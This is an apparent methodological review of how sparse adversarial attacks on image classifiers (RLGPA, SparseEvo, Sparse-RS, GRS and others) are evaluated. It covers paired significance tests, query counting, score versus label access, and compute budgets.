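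The starting noise is one possible cause, since Vo and colleagues found that SparseEvo worked better with salt-and-pepper noise than with other kinds. The trained weights or SparseEvo's settings may also have differed. More queries would hardly have helped, since SparseEvo's median in the later paper is the same after 200 queries as after 500.

This discrepancy changes the size of RLGPA's apparent lead. On CIFAR-10, its median is 0.26%, about an eighth of SparseEvo's in the same paper but more than half of SparseEvo's in the earlier one. On ImageNet, its advantage is nearly sixfold using the same paper's SparseEvo figure and twofold using the earlier one. RLGPA is ahead either way, but medians from different image sets give only a rough idea of the size of its lead.

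### The choice of reference attack

Vo and colleagues describe SparseEvo's success as comparable to that of PGD0, the white-box attack they treat as an ideal case. How closely the two compare depends partly on the threshold. In their untargeted test on 100 ImageNet images, PGD0 reduces the ResNet50's accuracy to 5% at a threshold of 0.2%, while SparseEvo with 5,000 queries reduces it to 17%. At 0.4%, both reduce it to zero. On the ViT, PGD0 is slightly stronger at 0.2% (31% accuracy against SparseEvo's 35%), but SparseEvo is stronger at 0.4% (7% against PGD0's 14%).

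A larger problem is that PGD0 is a weak stand-in for the best possible attack. Zhou and colleagues include sigma-zero as a second white-box reference, and it is far ahead at strict thresholds. These are the success rates in their targeted ImageNet tests, with 20,000 queries for the two decision-based attacks:

| Attack | ResNet50, 0.1% | ResNet50, 0.5% | ViT, 0.1% | ViT, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
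| Sigma-zero, extended | 60.5% | 100% | 57.5% | 98.0% |
| PGD0 | 1.0% | 73.5% | 1.5% | 41.5% |
| RLGPA | 3.5% | 75.5% | 3.5% | 73.0% |
| SparseEvo | 0.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 15.5% |

RLGPA looks as good as the white-box attack PGD0, or better, at some thresholds, but at 1% on the ResNet50 PGD0 leads by 97.0% to 88.5%. RLGPA trails sigma-zero, the other white-box attack, by about 25 points at 0.5% and by more than 50 at 0.1%. In targeted attacks on the ResNet50, its median sparsity is almost four times sigma-zero's (0.34% against 0.09%), although Zhou and colleagues say that it reaches sparsity levels comparable to both white-box attacks.

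Cinà and colleagues designed sigma-zero for untargeted use only. Zhou and colleagues wrote the targeted version by replacing its loss with a margin for the target class, and they say that it isn't an official result. Each success shows that a change of that size exists, so the table is good evidence that PGD0 misses many small changes. It is weaker evidence of how good a targeted sigma-zero could be, because a different implementation might do better.

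### How much a sample of 100 or 200 images can show

If $\hat p$ is the success rate on $n$ independently drawn images, an approximate 95% interval for the rate on all such images is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

RLGPA's 75.5% success rate on 200 ImageNet images has a standard error of 0.030, so the interval is about 6 points either way, from 69.5% to 81.5%. For its 61% on 100 CIFAR-10 images (targeted, at a 1% threshold), the interval is about 10 points either way, from 51% to 71%. The drop from 61% to 59% in the separate CIFAR-10 test could therefore be due to sampling variation alone.

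The formula fails when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. Pointwise succeeds on none of the 100 images in the same CIFAR-10 test, so the formula would give an interval of zero width. But an attack with a true rate of 3% would fail on all 100 images about one time in twenty, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about 3%.

These intervals account only for the variation from sampling different images from the same dataset, not for differences between networks or tasks. Suya and colleagues criticise evaluations of black-box attacks for relying on overall success rates and ignoring how success varies across examples and tasks. An overall rate can hide large differences such as RLGPA's, which clearly leads on the ResNet50 but clearly trails on the ViT.

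### Why two attacks on the same images need a paired test

Checking whether two attacks' intervals overlap ignores that both attacks ran on the same images. An image that is easy for one sparse attack is often easy for another. Images that are easy for both raise both success rates but don't help show which attack is better.

McNemar's test, which the GRS experiments use, therefore counts only the disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first attack succeeds, and $c$ the number on which only the second does. If the attacks are equally good, each of the $b+c$ disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven from fair tosses, is

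$$p=\min\!\left(1,\ 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right).$$

Suppose attack A succeeds on 151 of 200 images (75.5%) and attack B on 140 (70.0%). The difference of 5.5 points looks small beside intervals of 6 points either way. These are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 136 | 15 | 4 | 45 | 0.02 |
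| Case 2 | 116 | 35 | 24 | 25 | 0.19 |

In case 1, the attacks disagree on 19 images and only A succeeds on 15 of them, a split that would rarely occur by chance. In case 2, they disagree on 59 images and only A succeeds on 35, which could easily occur by chance. The published success rates would be the same in both cases.

In the results of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the gap between two attacks is significant on one model, but a gap twice as large on another isn't. On the standard ResNet-50 at 100 pixels, GRS leaves 0.9% of 1,000 images unbroken and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble leaves 0.3%. Six images are broken by only one of the attacks, and the ensemble breaks all six, so the difference is significant ($p=0.03$). On the Salman ResNet-50 at 20 pixels, GRS leaves 20.3% unbroken and the ensemble leaves 19.1%. GRS alone breaks 22 images and the ensemble alone breaks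 34, so the difference isn't significant.

Zhou and colleagues use a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare versions of RLGPA. It ranks the images by how much the two versions' pixel or value counts differ and checks whether the larger differences tend to favour one version. It uses more information than McNemar's test, because a reduction from 60 values to 35 affects the result even if the threshold is 30. But they publish no such test comparing RLGPA with SparseEvo.

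### Which of RLGPA's reversals could be luck

The published totals still limit the possible p-values from McNemar's test. For example, if RLGPA succeeds on 99 of 100 images and SparseEvo on 95, their outcomes differ on at least four images and at most six. The next table gives the resulting range of p-values, assuming both attacks ran once on each of the same images.

| Test | Threshold | RLGPA | SparseEvo | Possible p-values |
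|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 1,000 queries | 5% | 24 of 100 | 90 of 100 | below 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 queries | 5% | 99 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 queries | 1% | 61 of 100 | 25 of 100 | below 0.001 |
| ViT, untargeted, 2,000 queries | 0.1% | 65 of 200 | 54 of 200 | 0.001 to 0.36 |
| ViT, untargeted, 2,000 queries | 0.5% | 103 of 200 | 148 of 200 | below 0.001 |
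| ResNet50, targeted, 20,000 queries | 0.1% | 7 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

Both of SparseEvo's wins are statistically significant for images like these, no matter how much the two attacks' successes overlap. The evidence for RLGPA's lead in each reversal is weaker. On CIFAR-10, at 2,000 queries and a 5% threshold, it leads by four images, which isn't significant whatever the overlap. RLGPA is clearly the better attack at 2,000 queries, but the evidence for this comes from the 1% threshold. On the ViT, its lead at 0.1% would be significant only if the attacks had different outcomes on no more than 25 images. So the ViT results show that RLGPA loses at 0.5% but don't firmly show that it wins at 0.1%.

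In the last row of the table, the p-value is 0.03 if RLGPA's seven successes include the one image on which SparseEvo succeeded, and 0.07 if they don't.

### Several targets per image, and random seeds

Running a targeted attack towards several classes on the same image gives more results, but they aren't independent. An image that the model is barely confident about is probably easy to push into many classes. For example, the 1,000 targeted ImageNet runs of Vo and colleagues come from 200 images.

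If $m$ is the number of targets per image and $r$ is the correlation between results on the same image, the runs are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $n=200$, $m=5$ and a made-up correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs are worth about 455. The interval around a success rate of 50% is then 4.6 points either way, compared with 3.1 if one treats all the runs as independent. If every image were either easy for all five targets or hard for all five, the runs would be worth only 200, and the interval would be 6.9 points. McNemar's test would be overconfident for the same reason. One remedy is to resample whole images, keeping all the targets of an image together. (RLGPA's learning also links its results on different images, so the simple intervals aren't exact for it either.)

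Most of these attacks also make random choices, so their results vary somewhat between runs on the same images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports three random seeds for GRS on each ImageNet model at 50 pixels, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.5 points. This variation is small compared with the 9.8 points between Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD on XCiT, but it matters in close comparisons. On the standard ResNet-50, for example, GRS is level with the ensemble in the main table but significantly weaker with one of the three seeds.

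The main tables use the first seed, which does better than the three-seed average on all five models, but by at most 0.3 points. The difference may well be a coincidence.

Seeds can matter far more for an attack that contains a neural network. Zhou and colleagues ran RLGPA with five untrained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The median count averaged 217.5 colour values across the five networks, with a standard deviation of 169.3, but the best network had a median of only 29.0. Someone who ran only that seed would conclude that RLGPA hardly needs training.

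### Thresholds and settings chosen after seeing the results

Because the gap between two attacks varies with the threshold, an experimenter who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make the gap look larger. If two equally good attacks were compared at ten thresholds, and the tests were independent with a 5% chance of a false positive each, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Success rates at neighbouring thresholds come from the same pixel counts, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

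Zhou and colleagues set the "strict" threshold at 1% for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.5% for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.1% for untargeted attacks. In the published rates, RLGPA's lead over SparseEvo is largest at the strict threshold for every ImageNet task at the full query limit, and for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On the ResNet50, for instance, its lead in untargeted attacks is 67.5 points at 0.1%, 27.5 at 0.5% and 12.0 at 1%.

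This doesn't show that they chose the thresholds for that reason. A threshold that almost every image misses, or almost every image meets, is a poor way to compare attacks, so it's sensible to use a looser one for harder tasks. They also plot the full curves, but the abstract gives the most favourable view of the results, with 61% against 25% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% against 29.0% on the ResNet50.

The choice of settings raises the same problem, and both papers handle it carefully. On CIFAR-10, RLGPA had a success rate of 63% with groups of about 1% of the changed values and 59% with groups of 0.2%. The paired difference wasn't significant ($p=0.09$), and Zhou and colleagues kept 0.2% rather than pick the best row after seeing the evaluation set. This was the right decision, because in their targeted ImageNet test with three seeds, the median perturbed fraction after 20,000 queries was still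 1.99% with 1% groups, compared with 0.30% with 0.2% groups.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* avoids the problem by choosing its settings on images that it doesn't use for evaluation. The final ImageNet settings were the best of nine combinations tried on two models, so luck probably contributed to their advantage over GRS0 on the selection images. That advantage was 3.2 points on one model and 1.8 on the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 on new images. On three models not used in the selection, it was between 0.9 and 1.6 points.

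## Did the attacks get the same queries and the same information?

The usual reason for limiting queries, given by Duwe, Münz and Hoos in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, is that whoever runs the model may notice heavy use and cut the attacker off. A limit of 10,000 queries can mean different things for different attacks, because papers differ in which queries they count, and a query can return anything from one label to a thousand scores.

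### Which queries count

RLGPA's count includes the query that checks its starting image but not any queries spent finding that image, because the attack receives it as an input. *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) also counts the queries spent on failed starts. Its decision-based attack splits both the original image and an image of another class into a smooth background and a sparse layer of details, such as edges. It then moves the original's details towards the other image's in steps, and queries the model after each step.

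If the model still gives the correct label after $M$ steps, LSDAT tries another starting image, up to 100 in the main experiments. If $j$ starts fail and the next one succeeds at step $n$, the attack has used $jM+n$ queries. For example, with two steps per start, an attack that fails from thirty starts and then succeeds at the first step of the next uses 61 queries, but counting only the successful start would give one.

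Experimenters may also leave checks for success out of the query count. As a baseline for Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues adapted JSMA, an older white-box attack, to work from scores. After every ten queries, it changes $k$ pixels and uses an uncounted query to check whether the model errs. A run with a limit of 10,000 queries can therefore make about 11,000. The extra queries favour the baseline and could matter in a closer comparison, but here it succeeded on only 33.5% of images on the VGG network at $k=50$, against 97.6% for Sparse-RS.

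CornerSearch was designed to change few pixels rather than to save queries. It first ranks the pixels, using eight queries for each, which takes 401,408 queries on ImageNet. It then makes up to 200,000 more to test combinations of pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it would stop after testing 1,250 pixels, or 2.5% of the image. Croce and colleagues therefore allowed it about 600,000 queries, sixty times as many as the other black-box attacks, and describe it as "only partially comparable". Sparse-RS did better despite its lower limit, which strengthens its result.

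The query count should also include restarts. On the digit classifiers ABS and Binary ABS, Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS five times with 10,000 queries per run, so they gave CornerSearch the same total of 50,000.

### Success against queries at a fixed number of pixels

An experimenter can plot success against queries at a fixed pixel budget by recording the query at which the attack on each image first succeeds. The table gives Croce and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries. Both averages include every image the model classified correctly before the attack, and a failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

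| Network, pixels | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, $k=50$ | Sparse-RS | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| VGG, $k=50$ | PGD0 from scores | 49.1% | 5,563 | 10,000 |
| VGG, $k=150$ | Sparse-RS | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| VGG, $k=150$ | PGD0 from scores | 68.1% | 3,447 | 42 |
| ResNet, $k=50$ | Sparse-RS | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet, $k=50$ | PGD0 from scores | 38.0% | 6,458 | 10,000 |
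| ResNet, $k=150$ | Sparse-RS | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| ResNet, $k=150$ | PGD0 from scores | 59.4% | 4,263 | 240 |

This version of PGD0 has no access to gradients. It estimates them by comparing the loss when random noise is added to the image with the loss when the same noise is subtracted from it. Each estimate takes two queries, so 10,000 queries allow at most 5,000 gradient steps.

On VGG with a budget of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeds on every image and needs at most 25 queries for half of them. The mean is almost seven times the median because a few hard images need far more queries. Cutting the budget to 50 pixels raises the median to 88 and the mean to 737, so a query count is hard to interpret without the pixel budget.

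The attack's goal affects the number of queries even more. In targeted attacks on VGG with 150 pixels and a limit of 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeds on 98.2% of images, but it uses a median of 4,914 queries and a mean of 9,895.

An attack can have a low median query count even if it fails on many images. PGD0's median of 42 queries on VGG at $k=150$ looks close to Sparse-RS's 25, but PGD0 fails on almost a third of the images.

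### Averages that leave out the failures

Suppose two attacks run on 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 50 images, using 100 queries on each. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 with the same number of queries, and on another 40 with 2,000 queries each.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Mean over each attack's successes | 100 | 944 |
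| Mean over the 50 images both break | 100 | 100 |
| Mean over all images, failures at the limit | 5,050 | 1,850 |

B matches A on every image that A breaks and also breaks 40 more, yet its mean over successes is nine times as high. The 40 extra images raise B's mean, but A's mean leaves them out because A failed on them. Comparing the attacks only on images that both break removes this bias, but it also ignores B's extra successes.

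Counting failures at the limit gives the more sensible order. If $S$ is the success rate, $m$ the mean over successes and $Q$ the limit, the mean over all images is

$$\bar q=S\,m+(1-S)\,Q=\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr),$$

where $S(q)$ is the share of images broken within $q$ queries. The sum is the area above the success curve. An attack whose curve is never below another's therefore can't have the higher mean.

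But this mean depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were 100,000 and neither attack broke any more images, A's mean would be 50,050 and B's 10,850. Two such means are comparable only if the attacks had the same limit.

The formula also recovers the mean number of queries over successful attacks from published results. On the ResNet at $k=50$, this mean is about 670 for Sparse-RS and 680 for PGD0. The two attacks would look equally efficient by that measure, although Sparse-RS breaks 94.6% of the images and PGD0 only 38.0%.

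Stopping early can lower an attack's average query count even when the attack rarely succeeds. Croce and colleagues also tested attacks that change one square patch of the image, among them TPA, which stops early to save queries. In targeted tests on VGG with a limit of 50,000 queries, TPA succeeded on 5.1% of images and used 29,934 queries on average. LOAP, run with estimated gradients, succeeded on 23.9% and used 44,134. TPA's average is a fair measure of the queries it made, but it would be above 47,000 if each failure counted as 50,000 queries. Croce and colleagues note TPA's early stopping beside its figures.

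Esmaeili and colleagues average over successes only. With changes limited to 1% of the image, LSDAT with random starts succeeds on 60.6% of images on a ResNet-50 and needs 17.6 queries on average. A failed attack has tried all 100 starting images, at one query or more each. The mean over all images is therefore at least

$$0.606\times17.6+0.394\times100\approx50.$$

The rival attack, GeoDA, succeeds on 47.0% of images and has a listed "average" of 500 queries in every row, whatever the limit on the change. The 500 looks like GeoDA's query limit. If so, the comparison is between the queries LSDAT needed when it succeeded and the most GeoDA could use on any image. LSDAT probably needs fewer queries, but the 28-fold difference between the two numbers is larger than a like-for-like count would show.

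### Labels and scores

Zhou and colleagues compare RLGPA's query efficiency only with that of Pointwise and SparseEvo, which also use labels alone. They leave out score-based attacks such as Sparse-RS because a score query returns much more information than a label query, so counting the two equally would be unfair.

RLGPA uses each answer only to learn whether the image is still adversarial, so 2,000 queries give it at most 2,000 bits about the image under attack. A score-based attacker can get many bits from each score.

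A simplified model shows what this is worth. Take a linear classifier with $d$ features that are either on or off. Learning all its weights takes about $d$ queries, or 150,528 if there are as many features as colour values in an ImageNet image. Croce and colleagues prove that a version of Sparse-RS that swaps one feature at a time can do with far fewer. To find $k$ features that are all among the $m$ most useful ones, it needs on average fewer than

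$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

queries. For $k=50$ and $m=5{,}000$, that is about 9,000. The search works because the score reveals after each swap whether the swap helped, which a label seldom does. (Real networks aren't linear, so the bound is only a rough guide to them.)

Zhou and colleagues are right that giving both attacks the same number of queries wouldn't make the comparison equal. But a score-based attacker can always ignore the scores, so extra information can't make the best possible attack worse. Matching Sparse-RS with the same number of queries would be an impressive result for RLGPA. If RLGPA fell behind, readers couldn't tell from the success rates alone whether the cause was the missing scores or a weaker search.

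Leaving out score-based attacks avoids an unfair ranking, but it hides how much an attacker loses by seeing only labels. Someone who runs a model needs that comparison to judge whether returning scores is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues show white-box attacks as references without ranking them by queries, and they could have treated Sparse-RS the same way. BruSLeAttack (2024), a score-based sparse attack that uses Bayesian search, would have been another candidate. It was designed by Vo and colleagues, who also designed SparseEvo.

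In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, Sparse-RS succeeded on 94.6% of images with 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, and RLGPA succeeded on 89.0% at a threshold of 0.1% with 5,000 queries. Fifty pixels contain at most 150 colour values, just under 0.1% of the total, so every Sparse-RS success would also meet RLGPA's threshold. The tests used different images and perhaps differently trained networks, so the six-point gap doesn't show which attack is better. Still, RLGPA seems to do quite well for an attack that receives only labels. Sparse-RS's advantage may be more in speed, since it succeeded on half of its images within 150 queries.

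Attacks can also use information that doesn't come from queries. Against a ResNet-50, LSDAT succeeds on 24.4% of images with a single query and changes to 1% of each image. It can do this because the details it inserts come from a real image of another class. Query counts don't include that image, or the target-class photograph that targeted SparseEvo and RLGPA attacks start from.

### Why a long run can't stand in for a short one

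Sparse-RS's search schedule depends on the query limit. In the untargeted ImageNet tests, the attack starts by swapping 15% of its $k$ pixels at a time and ends by swapping 1.5%. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the swaps shrink after 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For any other limit, Croce and colleagues rescale these points in proportion.

With $k=150$, Sparse-RS therefore swaps nine pixels at a time at query 400 if the limit is 10,000 queries, but only four if the limit is 1,000. Its swaps shrink to their minimum of two pixels at query 8,000 with the larger limit and at query 800 with the smaller one.

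At query 1,000, the long run is still making coarse changes, so it might succeed on fewer of the images that need careful adjustment. It might also do better on others, because larger swaps explore more of the image. The same applies to GRS, which rescales its schedule to the number of steps.

RLGPA has no fixed schedule, but its planner, the network that chooses how to restore colour values, takes the remaining share of the query limit as an input. At query 1,000, that share is half in a run of 2,000 and zero in a run of 1,000. This input may affect the result, since success at a 1% threshold fell from 59% to 50% when Zhou and colleagues removed it together with information about the search phase. If RLGPA's results at half the query limit come from the middle of longer runs, it might have done somewhat better in runs with that lower limit.

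### Learning carried from one image to the next

Esmaeili and colleagues distinguish "isolated" attacks, which treat every image separately, from "non-isolated" ones, which use information from earlier images. LSDAT comes in both versions. The non-isolated one keeps a ranked list of starting images that have worked before and tries those first. On the ResNet-50 with changes limited to 1%, the list raises the success rate from 60.6% to 64.0% and lowers the mean number of queries per successful attack from 17.6 to 12.2.

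In another test, which limited Euclidean distance, one starting image produced 46.8% of all successes, at about three queries each. So few queries were needed partly because the attack had already identified that image while attacking others. The list is less useful on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It still saves queries there, but it lowers the success rate from 44.0% to 43.0%.

RLGPA's planner also learns across images. Zhou and colleagues tested several versions on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, in targeted attacks with 2,000 queries each:

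| Planner | Success at 1% | Mean changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from image to image | 59% | 35.6 |
| Trained on 120 other images, then frozen | 58% | 29.6 |
| One fixed rule, no learning | 57% | 33.7 |
| Random choices | 46% | 38.0 |
| Reset for every image | 21% | 112.3 |

The fall from 59% to 21% shows that RLGPA's neural network depends on earlier images, but not that a good attack needs them. The planner must record 128 decisions before its first update, and most single images don't provide that many. The version reset for every image therefore made only 107 updates in the whole test, compared with 7,936 for the full version, and its results equal those of a planner with training switched off. The last row in effect describes an untrained network, which does worse than random choices.

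The fixed rule is the more useful comparison. It tries groups of colour values in an order based on earlier tests on the same image, and it carries nothing over to the next image. With this rule, RLGPA becomes an isolated attack like SparseEvo and still succeeds on 57% of the images, which isn't significantly different from the full version ($p=0.85$). SparseEvo's 25% at the same threshold comes from another test, but the gap is wide enough that RLGPA's lead probably doesn't depend on learning across images. The 57% may be slightly too high, because the fixed rule was the strongest of those tried on these same 100 images.

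For the versions that do learn, "2,000 queries per image" is the cost of attacking one more image after others have paid for the training. Training on 120 images with 2,000 queries each takes about 240,000 queries. Spread over $N$ attacked images, the full cost per image is

$$2{,}000+\frac{240{,}000}{N}.$$

This comes to 4,400 queries per image when attacking 100 images and 2,024 when attacking 10,000. Attacking a single image would take 242,000. Less training might be enough. On a separate set of 20 images, the planner succeeded on 60% after training on 40 images and on 65% after training on 120. But training on 40 images still takes about 80,000 queries.

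The version that learns during the evaluation needs no separate training, but it attacks the first few images with a nearly untrained planner. It makes about 80 decisions per image, and its first update comes partway through the second image. A success rate over 100 images therefore includes a few of these early attacks, and a longer series would include proportionally fewer. The order of the images could also affect the result.

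### Passes and seconds

White-box attacks compute gradients, so their cost depends on how one counts a backward pass. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two. A step of GRS or Sparse-PGD then costs three units and a query by Sparse-RS costs one. AttackBench counts both kinds of pass equally. The choice changes how much cheaper GRS appears to be than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, which runs Sparse-PGD twice and Sparse-RS once:

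| Measure, at 10,000 steps per attack | GRS | Ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or queries | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 |
| Forward and backward passes, counted equally | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 |
| Backward pass counted as two | 30,000 | 70,000 | 2.3 |
| Seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 138–166 | 527–699 | 3.7–5.0 |

The first three rows are maximums per image, because an attack stops once it breaks an image and the rest of the ensemble then skips that image. On one of the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, projected Sparse-PGD leaves 9.4% of the images unbroken, so if it ran first, the other two attacks would run only on those. The full 70,000 units are used only on images that none of the three attacks breaks.

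The times are based on a different assumption, that all three attacks run on every image, so they are the sum of the three attacks' times. The ensemble normally skips images that are already broken, which would take less time. The number of passes is also a poor guide to speed. The official Sparse-RS code took between 277 and 423 seconds per 1,000 images, while projected Sparse-PGD took between 117 and 172, although Sparse-RS needs a third as many units per step.

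Comparing attacks at the same number of steps can favour gradient-based attacks. When GRS and Sparse-RS both run for 10,000 steps, GRS uses three times as much computation and also has access to the gradient. Sparse-RS would need 30,000 queries to match GRS's 30,000 units of computation.

The earlier comparison by Croce and colleagues instead gave Sparse-RS more computation than the white-box attacks. In the untargeted ImageNet tests, Sparse-RS had 10,000 queries, PGD0 had 2,000 iterations, and FMN and PDPGD had 1,000 each. If each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, or three units, PGD0 had 6,000 units and the other two had 3,000 each. Part of Sparse-RS's lead over the white-box attacks may therefore come from its extra computation, though PGD0's deficit at $k=50$ was large. In the targeted tests with the limit on colour values, PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS even though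 PDPGD had 30,000 units and Sparse-RS had 100,000.

*Propose with the Gradient* also ran GRS0, the earlier version of GRS, for 23,000 steps, or 69,000 units, to compare a single attack with the ensemble at a nearly equal budget. GRS0 was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, level in four and weaker in one. A larger budget can't explain this advantage.

How an attack divides its budget also matters. Two runs of GRS0 with different random seeds, at 10,000 steps each, used 60,000 units. When an image counted as broken if either run broke it, the two runs did better than the single run of 23,000 steps in nine of the 13 settings. The single run did better in three, including the two models trained against Sparse-PGD.

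Even a plain query can require much more computation on one model than on another. To make a prediction, the ABS classifiers run 50 steps of gradient descent and repeat the procedure 1,000 times, so ten thousand queries to such a model require far more computation than the same number of queries to an ordinary network.

For decision-based attacks, Duwe and colleagues report running time as well as the number of queries. Their attack, DACES, minimises Euclidean distance, so its success rates can't be compared with those of sparse attacks, but its way of counting queries is still relevant. It creates 23 candidate images per generation, and each image it submits to the model counts as one query. Because it submits only some of the candidates, it runs for 80% more generations within the same query limit. It therefore uses about 13 queries per generation instead of 23, so comparing attacks by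 number of generations would be misleading.

On ImageNet, DACES takes 25.0 seconds on average, while an older attack, (1+1)-CMA-ES, takes 300.5 seconds. Duwe and colleagues say the older attack is slower because it produces only one new image per iteration. A graphics processor can evaluate many images at once, so an attack that submits them in batches can finish much sooner with the same number of queries. The faster run time helps someone testing their own model, but not an attacker who faces a daily limit on queries.
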